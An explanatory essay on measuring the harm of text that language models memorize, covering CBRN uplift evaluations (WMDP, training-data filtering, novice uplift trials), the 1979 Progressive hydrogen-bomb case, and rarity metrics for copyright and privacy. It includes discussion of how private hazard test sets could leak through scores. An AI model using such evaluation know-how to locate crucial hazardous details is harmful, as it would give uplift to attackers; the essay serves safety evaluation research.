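A leaked home address mainly endangers the people who live there, but dangerous technical knowledge can harm people whom the text never mentions. That harm depends on how much the text adds to what a reader can do, which safety researchers call "uplift". In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) define uplift for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as the extra ability that a non-expert gains from a model, compared with public tools alone. A memorization score compares an output with the training data, so it leaves out both the reader and the public tools.

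### A textbook chapter and a left-hand thread

Suppose someone wants to repair an old pendulum clock. One model recites 400 words from a textbook on how pendulums keep time. Another writes only "The nut behind the dial has a left-hand thread." The standard fifty-token test counts the textbook passage, which is more than ten times the required length, but not the nine-word sentence, which is far too short. Yet any good library has a book about pendulums, while an owner who doesn't know about the thread will turn the nut the wrong way and break it.

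The sentence is more useful because it is harder to find elsewhere and the task depends on it, and each reason suggests a weight. An availability weight would be high for information that is hard to obtain without the model. A tester could estimate it by timing how long people take to find the information with a search engine. A dependence weight would be high for information the task requires, and a tester could estimate it from how often people fail without that information. Dependence resembles centrality in copyright, but it concerns importance to a task rather than to a work.

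Neither weight is enough by itself, whether it is how hard a fact is to find or how much the task depends on it. A clock's serial number may be very hard to find, but nobody needs it to repair the clock. The repair does require knowing that the clock must be wound, but that is common knowledge.

Suppose the repair has ten steps, and the owner has a 90% chance of getting each ordinary step right but only a 2% chance at a step with a hidden obstacle. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing the repair is the product of all ten:

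| | No help | Better advice on one ordinary step (90% → 99%) | The detail that removes one obstacle (2% → 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden obstacle | 0.8% | 0.9% | 35% |
| Two hidden obstacles | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.8% |

With one obstacle, the missing detail makes success 45 times as likely. With two obstacles, it also makes success 45 times as likely, but the owner will still almost certainly fail. The value of a detail depends on what else the person knows, so a tester can't judge it from the sentence alone.

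### Testing what a model knows

Researchers have mostly tested whether models know hazardous facts rather than whether they recite hazardous text. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced what became a standard question set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). The questions are a proxy because they cover knowledge related to dangerous work but not the dangerous details.

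WMDP tests recall, or at least recognition, since its questions are multiple choice. Its score is the percentage of correct answers, so a fact from a first-year course counts as much as one that few specialists know. A model can also score well without knowing much. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% by chance.

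O'Brien and colleagues tested whether removing a subject from a model's training data would keep knowledge of it out of the model. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some, they first filtered out documents related to dual-use biology, meaning research that people could use for good or harm. Their stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage.

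They then tested the models on 868 WMDP questions that other models could not guess from the options alone, and on 1,076 questions in a fill-in format, in which the model rated each possible answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the fill-in questions but performed normally on unrelated subjects. They also resisted further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

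But when O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it well. The filter had removed stored knowledge but not the ability to understand new material. O'Brien and colleagues add that a model that has to look something up probably offers limited uplift, because a person could use the same search tool. This argument about availability is only partly convincing, since a novice may not know what to search for or which result to believe.

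The filter uses neither weight. It discards both a textbook chapter and a page with a rare practical detail because they contain words on the list. A page that contains the crucial detail but only one listed word would stay in the training data.

No published study appears to have measured how much hazardous text language models reproduce word for word. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) tests whether models can still reproduce *Harry Potter* and BBC News articles after unlearning, but it measures hazardous knowledge only by correct answers to WMDP questions. A verbatim test would be useful for details that have to be exact, such as a number or a setting, but it would miss paraphrased instructions, which are usually just as easy to follow.

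### Weights that developers already use

For the April 2026 system card, or safety report, on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to rate how much the model helped with planning a biological or chemical attack. A score of 0 meant nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and a 4 meant rare, crucial insights that few experts could provide. The scale essentially measures how available the information is elsewhere. The median score was 2, meaning specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave a 4.

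Such ratings depend heavily on who gives them. When Anthropic used the same scale for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, two chemistry experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The experts had different scenarios and conversations with the model, but they also differed in what they already knew. One reviewer of the earlier model warned that it may seem most helpful in fields users don't know partly because they can't recognise its mistakes there.

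For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also measured something close to dependence. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult laboratory procedure. Graders scored each protocol on a 96-point scheme, including 18 critical points where any mistake would make the whole procedure fail. The twelve people who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and even the best protocol had two critical mistakes.

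An ordinary average would hide the difference between a protocol with two critical mistakes and one with only minor flaws. Even the number of critical mistakes is an imperfect measure, because a protocol still fails after the number drops from six to four, although the writer then needs less help from someone else.

These tests come closer than WMDP to measuring the harm, but they evaluate whole plans. Anthropic says it was not trying to elicit single pieces of information, so the results do not show how much any one recalled detail contributed.

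### Comparing people with and without a model

A more direct way to measure availability is to give some people a model and others only the internet. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, did this with 57 novices and eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. The novices could spend up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with models, or about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the model group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

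The exception was a long design task for which the researchers had given participants the key scientific paper. The group without models scored 0.58 and the group with them scored 0.53, a difference too small to matter. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having the paper meant participants had to read rather than search for information. We would expect this result under an availability weight, since a model adds little once people have the document they need. But the evidence is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task and some models refused to help.

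The models also helped in ways that have little to do with recalling a passage. An automated analysis of the participants' answers found that major error correction was 37 percentage points more common with a model. A memorization test would not detect this kind of help, because the user's own error does not appear in the training data.

Laboratory work gave a different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet alone or with leading models. The novices worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks without human guidance. Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

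So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show what a technique should look like.

One explanation for the low success rate is that the participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing something and can't easily learn from text. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans offered another in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, while newer 2026 models were more accurate. That fits the clock example, in which good advice on nine steps is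 almost useless without the tenth. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak also warn against relying on inexperience for protection, because the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

Gupta and colleagues ran the largest of these studies. They had 527 non-experts write attack plans for fictional scenarios, some with an unreleased Amazon model and some with only a search engine. Experts graded every stage without knowing which plans were written with the model. The study counted an improvement as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revisions of existing ones.

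Experts judged between 19% and 69% of the model-assisted plans to contain expert-level instruction, depending on the type of weapon. But only the radiological plans met the standard for material uplift. A test of instruction quality alone would have flagged all four categories, including those where people did about as well with a search engine. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test.

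All these studies measure practical help, though only Hong and colleagues tested it in a laboratory. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the same pattern across several generations of models, with large gains in information and small, uncertain gains in carrying out a whole project. But the trial models date from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Anthropic has said that its later Mythos 5, without safeguards, can significantly help well-resourced attackers.

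### An article about the hydrogen bomb

The studies treat help as a whole, whereas a weighted memorization score would have to assign a value to each piece of text. An American court faced a similar problem in 1979, when the government asked it to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine said any diligent person could find the same information in public sources. The government argued that even public information can become dangerous when somebody has "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it.

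In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) banned publication of an article's disputed technical parts until the case could be decided. He did so partly because he concluded that the article contained vital concepts he could not find in public, and partly because he found that it combined scattered public facts into a more complete and accurate account than anyone had published.

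In June, after other publications had printed articles on the subject, the magazine asked Warren to lift the ban. He refused, noting that possibly two of the three key concepts had been public when he imposed it, but only Morland's article explained all three accurately and in detail. The other articles were speculative and mixed important ideas with ones that might be irrelevant.

A score based on the rarity of single facts would have given the two public concepts little weight. But if a reader finds thirty plausible ideas in magazines and only three are correct, there are 4,060 possible sets of three. Someone who names the right set has provided valuable information, even if all thirty ideas are common. Similarly, a combination of ordinary facts can identify a person.

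According to a statement in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the basic "secret" took up only eleven lines of the manuscript. Warren thought the article could give a country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys", which describes information with high dependence well. But he added that "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement". The same eleven lines might save a medium-sized country years of work and be useless to an individual, so a tester has to decide whose task the weight should reflect.

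Availability was just as hard to define. The government had mistakenly declassified two reports containing the information, and they were on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. Warren ruled that this had not legally put them in the public domain, and he could not tell whether any foreign scientist had read them. A tester who checked only whether a public copy existed would have called the information available, but one who timed people searching for it, without telling them which reports to look for, might have concluded the opposite.

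The case ended without a final ruling. According to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the government dropped the case after newspapers published the information, and the article appeared in November 1979.

A language model trained on all the scattered sources could combine them, much as Morland did. Its answer might match none of them for more than a few words, because no training document contained the combined account. Gupta and colleagues warn that models may help non-experts turn dispersed information into a plan in this way. Weighting each memorized passage would not detect this danger, so somebody would also have to assess the answer as a whole.

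### Publishing the weights

A set of passages weighted by availability and dependence would be useful to an attacker because it would separate the parts of a large scientific literature that matter from the rest, which is much of what made Morland's article valuable. Even without the passages, people could learn where to look from a list of topics with high weights.

The lawsuit had this effect too. Warren's June ruling quotes an agreement by both sides that one of the misplaced library reports revealed what the government called "the essential secret" of the bomb. Readers who had been comparing speculative magazine articles now had official confirmation of which report to trust.

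The obvious answer is to keep the test set private and publish only the scores. Anthropic does something similar when it reports how many of a procedure's 18 critical points people got wrong without listing the points. Private tests also stay accurate for longer. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found questions from two public test sets online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of the sets early.

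But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the results. The creators of WMDP released their questions partly because earlier tests were private, which limited what other researchers could study. As a compromise, they published questions about neighbouring, less dangerous knowledge and required people to apply for access to the biology papers used in unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues likewise released their models but withheld the documents their filter had removed. This compromise works less well for weights, because a harmless detail can't stand in for a crucial one.

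A private test can also leak through its scores. If a developer could submit any text and receive an exact weighted score, they could delete one sentence at a time and see which deletion lowered the score most. The organisation running the test would need to limit submissions and report broad bands instead of exact numbers. It could let a few vetted outsiders inspect the items. Hong and colleagues did something similar before publishing their trial, when they asked a board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts to assess the risks.

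Researchers could still develop the method in public on harmless tasks such as clock repair. They could publish every passage and weight, and check whether high-weight details made novices more likely to succeed. Only the hazardous version would need to be secret, and outsiders would at least know how its weights were calculated.

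## How to calculate a weight for distinctiveness

A tester can estimate availability and dependence by watching people attempt a task. There is no such task for a line of poetry or a phone number, so researchers have looked for weights that a computer can calculate from the text. Each proposal measures how unusual a passage is by comparing it with a reference, such as a second language model, a large collection of documents or a set of machine-written alternatives. Someone still has to decide whether an unusual passage can do harm.

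### What an overlap score picks out

In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) used ordinary overlap scores to test the language-technology company Tilde's multilingual model for memorization. They gave the model the first half of each of 965 documents from the last part of its training data and compared its continuation with the second half. They used ChrF++, which scores shared words and short character sequences out of 100, and looked more closely at the 51 documents that scored above 45.

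Of those 51, 23 were translation documents and 13 were computer code. The first half of each translation document contained sentences in one language, and the second half contained their translations, so a model could score highly by translating well, without having memorized anything. Several short texts scored highly because the model wrote about the same topic. In the English and French documents, it copied boilerplate such as web-page headers and then wrote something different. Among the ordinary prose that the paper explains, only an Estonian medical text looked like a memorized document, and the training data contained several copies of it.

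Predictable text also affects tests that require an exact match. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on deduplicated web text. When there was little training text, the models could complete every sequence from a 32-token prompt. With more text, the success rate fell and then levelled off at almost exactly the rate for text the models had never seen. At that point, ordinary prediction could explain all the successful extractions.

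By contrast, *Beyond Frequency* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) suggests that overlap scores mostly find unusual text. It tested the Pythia models on about 10,000 sequences and counted a sequence as memorized if the output contained more than half of the sequence's two-token runs. It reports that about 79% of the memorized sequences had low redundancy, meaning that their tokens were hard to predict from one another.

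But their formula can only give values between 1 and 2, and the averages they report are above 4. Those averages would fit the ordinary entropy of a 32-token prompt, which measures how varied its tokens are and cannot exceed 5 bits. If that is what they calculated, their labels are reversed, and most of the memorized sequences had repetitive prompts. They also conclude in their abstract that more redundant content is more memorable, which contradicts the 79%. Because of these inconsistencies, the study can't settle the question.

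### Surprisal under a reference model

The simplest weight is the surprisal of a passage under a reference model, a language model other than the one being tested:

surprisal = −log₂ P(passage)

The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its surprisal is the sum of their surprisals. A token with a probability of one half adds 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand adds about 10. The tester needs a reference model that reports token probabilities. An advantage of surprisal is that it works on any passage, including one that appears in no collection of documents.

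Morris and colleagues build a measure of memorization from it. They take the surprisal under the reference model and subtract the surprisal under whichever of the two models predicts the passage better:

memorized bits = surprisal under reference − the smaller of the two surprisals

If a sentence has a surprisal of 60 bits under the reference model and 12 bits under the tested model, the tested model has memorized 48 bits of it. If the reference model predicts the sentence at least as well as the tested model, the amount memorized is zero. For example, a training document might give the value of 2¹⁰⁰. An exact-match test would count the answer as memorized, but a model that is good at arithmetic could calculate it, and so could a good reference model.

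The reference model should receive the same prompt as the tested model. Otherwise, a name that the prompt supplied, such as "Frodo" in Cooper's example, would get the highest score. With the prompt, the reference model can easily predict "Frodo", so the name adds very little.

### Document frequency

Search engines have long used inverse document frequency to give rare words more weight. For a collection of N documents, of which n contain the passage, the score is:

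inverse document frequency = log₂(N ÷ n)

The tester needs a large, searchable collection of documents, ideally the training data. The score's strength is that anyone can check it. For example, a lawyer who doubts that a phrase appears in only twenty documents can open and read those documents.

Counting the whole phrase is best, because a memorable phrase can consist entirely of common words, as Hamlet's does. Morris and colleagues instead averaged the rarity of a document's individual words, using each word's total number of occurrences. That total can differ greatly from the number of documents that contain the word. For example, a code that one web page repeats a thousand times looks fairly common by total occurrences, but it appears in only one document.

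One model, trained on a mostly English dataset, memorized documents with rarer words more strongly. The highest-scoring document was a Japanese advertisement for a hostel, and the next was an automatic notice from a Japanese forum about a topic with no replies. Both are stock text, and they looked rare only because nearly everything else was in English. A tester should therefore count within the same language, and preferably within the same kind of document.

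### The compression ratio

An older method uses zlib, a program that shortens files mainly by replacing repeated sequences with references to earlier ones. Researchers extracting text from GPT-2 in 2020 first looked for samples with very low surprisal under GPT-2. Many of these just repeated a phrase such as "I love you", so the researchers then divided each sample's average surprisal by its compressed size. Repetitive text has a high ratio because it compresses to a very small size. A low ratio meant that GPT-2 could predict the text easily even though zlib could not shorten it much.

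In one set of samples, 59 of the 100 that the researchers chose by this ratio were memorized, compared with 9 of the 100 they chose by surprisal alone. The method's strength is that it needs no document collection or second language model.

However, zlib gives a poor weight for distinctiveness because it detects repetition only within a text. A licence that appears on a million websites may not repeat itself. The method mostly found common text such as news headlines and licences, and only one random-looking string. Comparing GPT-2 with each of two smaller versions found 13 and 10 such strings. Zlib also can't measure the distinctiveness of short secrets, because it adds a few bytes of overhead that make a ten-digit number longer.

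### Models trained with and without a document

Counterfactual memorization measures how much a model's performance on a passage depends on having trained on it:

counterfactual memorization = average score of models trained with the passage − average score of models trained without it

Suppose models trained on a diary complete one of its sentences 90% of the time, and otherwise identical models trained without the diary do so 15% of the time, a difference of 75 percentage points. For a licence notice, the two figures might be 95% and 94%, because removing one copy leaves thousands of others. This measure is useful because it separates the effect of one document from the effect of everything else the model has learned.

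Counterfactual memorization sets a different standard for each passage. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) compares it with a test that applies one fixed cut-off to every string. The two methods give different answers for when a model begins to memorize a given string, because some strings are easier than others to predict without memorizing them.

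This requires a set of models trained both ways, which takes far too much compute for large models. Using an earlier version of the same model as a substitute, as Meeus and colleagues did, takes less. The later version of OLMo 3 32B completed 1.6% of one set of Python functions almost word for word, but the earlier version already completed 1.2%. Reporting only the 1.6% would have greatly exaggerated the effect of the later training.

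### Comparing a work with generated alternatives

An author's choices are easier to judge beside the choices that other people would have made. Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, have a model generate many alternatives from the same description and calculate how far the work is from them on average:

originality = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) ÷ n

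Here d₁ is the distance between the work and the first alternative, d₂ is the distance between the work and the second, and so on. The tester needs a generative model, a description and a way of measuring distance. The method's strength is that it measures how much a work differs from the usual treatment of its subject, not only how rare it is.

Chiba-Okabe and Su tested the originality score on pictures of Mario and Winnie the Pooh, using 40 generated images for each estimate. Both characters scored higher than typical generated images, especially when the description was vague, such as "a mustachioed character". They also used the score to avoid copying by generating 20 images and keeping the least original one. When users asked one image model for 50 famous characters by name, an average of 6.7 recognisable characters still appeared after the prompts were rewritten. Adding the originality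 score reduced that to 3.3.

They did not test the method on text, where the choice of distance matters a great deal. Neither a measure based on meaning nor one based on shared words isolates the author's expression. A measure based on meaning would put a brilliant sentence close to a dull paraphrase of it. A measure based on shared words would put them far apart, but it would do the same for two dull sentences that used different words.

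### Three outputs, four rankings

Suppose a model can produce a 100-token licence notice, a private ten-digit phone number, and this eleven-word line from a recent novel:

> Aunt Vera ironed tablecloths as though they had testified against her.

The figures below are illustrative. The line has 15 tokens and the phone number has 4 (three groups of three digits and a single digit). The reference model was not trained on the novel or the number.

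- Surprisal: the reference model gives each token of the licence a probability of 90%, or 0.152 bits, which makes 100 × 0.152 = 15.2 bits. It gives each token of the line a probability of 1 in 32, or 5 bits, which makes 15 × 5 = 75 bits. All ten-digit numbers are equally likely, so the phone number has log₂(10¹⁰) = 33.2 bits.
- Document frequency: in a collection of a billion documents, a million contain the licence, 20 contain the line and 2 contain the number. The scores are log₂(1,000) = 10.0, log₂(50,000,000) = 25.6 and log₂(500,000,000) = 28.9.
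- Harm: a panel gives each output a weight from 0 to 1 for copyright and another for privacy. The tester multiplies each weight by the extraction probability, the chance that the model produces the text on a single try.

| Illustrative figures | Licence | Line | Phone number | Highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100 | 15 | 4 | licence, line, number |
| Surprisal | 15.2 bits | 75 bits | 33.2 bits | line, number, licence |
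| Document frequency score | 10.0 | 25.6 | 28.9 | number, line, licence |
| Extraction probability | 80% | 5% | 2% | licence, line, number |
| Copyright weight × probability | 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.030 | 0 × 0.02 = 0 | line, licence, number |
| Privacy weight × probability | 0 × 0.8 = 0 | 0 × 0.05 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 | number, then a tie at 0 |

The usual fifty-token test would count only the licence. Both rarity measures rank the licence last, which is an improvement, but one ranks the line first and the other ranks the phone number first.

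The surprisal ranking also depends on how the tester treats length. Total surprisal grows with every token, so a 1,000-token licence of the same kind would have 152 bits, twice as many as the line. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for length, but it puts the phone number first, with 8.3 bits per token to the line's 5. Almost any short string of random characters would also rank above a good sentence.

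Most of the judgement goes into setting the harm weights. The panel gave the phone number no copyright weight because it is a fact, and gave the licence very little because its authors want people to copy it. Neither reason could have been calculated from the text alone.

### When a line becomes famous

If the novel becomes a bestseller and the line about Aunt Vera spreads to two million web pages, the line's document frequency score falls from 25.6 to log₂(500) = 9.0, below the licence notice's score. Newer reference models will also predict the line easily. The line is still as creative as before, and its author may now have more reason to object to copying.

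Originality estimation can fail in the same way. When Chiba-Okabe and Su used the description "an Italian plumber", the image model tended to draw something like Mario. The real Mario then scored lower on originality than typical generated images, because he was close to most of the alternatives. They warn that choosing the least original image can be counterproductive in this case, since it may be the one most like Mario. They address this by varying the wording of the description, but whoever writes the descriptions still strongly influences the score.

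For text, a tester could count only documents from before the novel came out. The line would then have a count of zero, so the tester would need a rule for zero counts, such as treating them as one. Alternatively, the tester could count all the pages that credit the line to the novel as a single source.

An early count shows how unusual the line was when the author wrote it, but according to Haviv and colleagues, American judges decide whether an expression had become generic by the time of the alleged infringement. A person therefore has to read some of the two million pages and decide whether people are quoting the novel or using the phrase as ordinary English. Most famous lines never become everyday expressions, though the title of Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22* has.

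### When the reference model has memorized the text too

Now suppose that the reference model was trained on the novel and gives each token of the line a probability of 95%. The line's surprisal under the reference model is then 15 × 0.074 = 1.1 bits instead of 75. The tested model produces the line 5% of the time, so its surprisal is log₂(20) = 4.3 bits. With the original reference model, Morris and colleagues' formula gives 75 − 4.3 = 70.7 memorized bits. With the new one, it gives 1.1 − 1.1 = 0, although a user would still get the line about once in twenty tries.

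This can easily happen in practice. For their experiments on text, Morris and colleagues used a larger reference model trained on all the tested model's data and much more. That helped them separate general knowledge from details of a small dataset, but it would be a bad way to test whether a commercial model has memorized a popular book. Meeus and colleagues had a milder version of the problem, because their reference model had earlier been trained on some of the code they tested.

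One way to avoid using a reference model that has memorized the book is to choose one trained before the book was published, or one whose training data is public and does not include the book. A tester who can't be sure about any single model could use several and keep the highest surprisal, since it is less likely that all of them have memorized the passage.

An older model will also assign low probability to some ordinary text. Its training data may not include the name of a recent prime minister or a new medicine, so a routine news report could score as high as a poem. Somebody has to read the high-scoring passages and remove the ones that scored high only because their content is new.

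### When a random string harms nobody

Surprisal has the same weakness as exposure. A random 128-bit identifier scores 128 bits, more than the line and the phone number combined, even if it only identifies a version of free software.

Software can recognise many public identifiers by their format and give them a weight of zero. This is risky because a secret key can contain the same kind of characters as a harmless version number. The surrounding text often helps to tell them apart, and the owner of a key can check whether it still works. A revoked key is harmless, but revoking it does not change its surprisal.

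A person still has to decide what the string gives access to and who might be harmed.

### When importance depends on the whole work

The calculations so far use only the passage and some outside comparison, so they cannot measure how central the passage is to the work. In a detective story, the sentence that names the murderer, such as "It was the doctor", could easily score lower on every measure than an incidental description of a room.

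There seems to be no established formula for centrality, but a tester could approximate it, for example by removing a passage from the book, asking a language model to summarize the rest, and checking how much the summary changes. This might well identify the sentence about the doctor. It would probably miss a beautiful paragraph that doesn't affect the plot, and it could miss a crucial fact that the book states twice.

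Another approach is to count how often reviewers quote each passage. That is closer to the evidence from *Time* in *Harper & Row*. But reviewers avoid giving away endings, so they may never quote the most important page of a detective story.

Either method could produce candidate passages for human readers to judge. The readers may disagree, and reporting that seven out of ten chose a passage would be more honest than giving it a centrality score of 0.7 without explanation.

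### Separate scores or one total

Copyright and privacy scores can't be meaningfully ranked against each other, because the order depends on the scale chosen for each weight, and no experiment can establish how many copied sentences are as bad as one leaked phone number. In the illustrative table, the line has a copyright score of 0.030 and the phone number has a privacy score of 0.018, so the line ranks first if they are put on one scale. If the panel had doubled the privacy weight by using a scale from 0 to 2, the phone number would score 0.036 and rank first instead.

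A total can also hide an increase in one risk. Suppose an update lowers a model's copyright score from 0.030 to 0.005 but raises its privacy score from 0.018 to 0.040. The total falls from 0.048 to 0.045, even though the privacy risk has more than doubled.

Developers sometimes need to make a single decision, such as whether to release the update. They can set a separate limit for each harm and hold back a model that exceeds any of them. The limits are still matters of judgement, but at least other people can see and argue about them.

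Separate scores also allow for different tests. Wei and colleagues report copyright results separately in their experiments with inserted texts. In one copyright test, they took pairs of sentences with the same meaning, inserted one of each pair into the training data, and checked which one the trained model assigned a higher probability. Models began to favor the inserted wording after as few as four repetitions. Because both sentences express the same content, this result reflects memory of the wording, which is what copyright protects. The test would make little sense for privacy, because if the sentences contained someone's address, either one would reveal it.

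The harm from repeated leaks also adds up differently. Over 100 tries, a model with a 5% chance of producing the line will produce it about five times, and each copy might matter to the publisher. Most of the damage from leaking the phone number occurs the first time a hostile stranger sees it, so the chance of at least one leak is the more useful figure. At 2% per try, that chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, over 100 tries. Multiplying a weight by the probability for a single try makes the phone number look safer than it is.

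### Reporting the weight beside the length

A tester should report the weight of a match separately from its length, because length helps to show whether the model memorized the passage or produced it by chance, while the weight helps to show whether the match matters. Multiplying them gives a number that could describe either a long, ordinary passage or a short, distinctive one.

For the line about Aunt Vera, a useful entry would be "11 words, 75 bits, 20 documents, 5% per try." A privacy or copyright specialist could then sort the results by whichever figure is relevant. The entry should also name the reference model, the document collection and their dates, since changing any of these can change the score.

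Cooper objects that a coverage total for a whole book hides the lengths of the matches, and adding weights would not fix this. A weighted coverage of 20% might come from one very distinctive chapter or from thousands of slightly unusual phrases. Plotting each match's length against its weight would show the difference.

A weighted score needs a negative control too. If a novel from the training data scores 2,000 bits, the tester should repeat the procedure with a similar novel published after training. A score of 1,900 bits for the new novel would mean that the weights mostly measured how unusual the authors' vocabulary was, while a score of 100 bits would be good evidence that the model memorized distinctive parts of the older novel.
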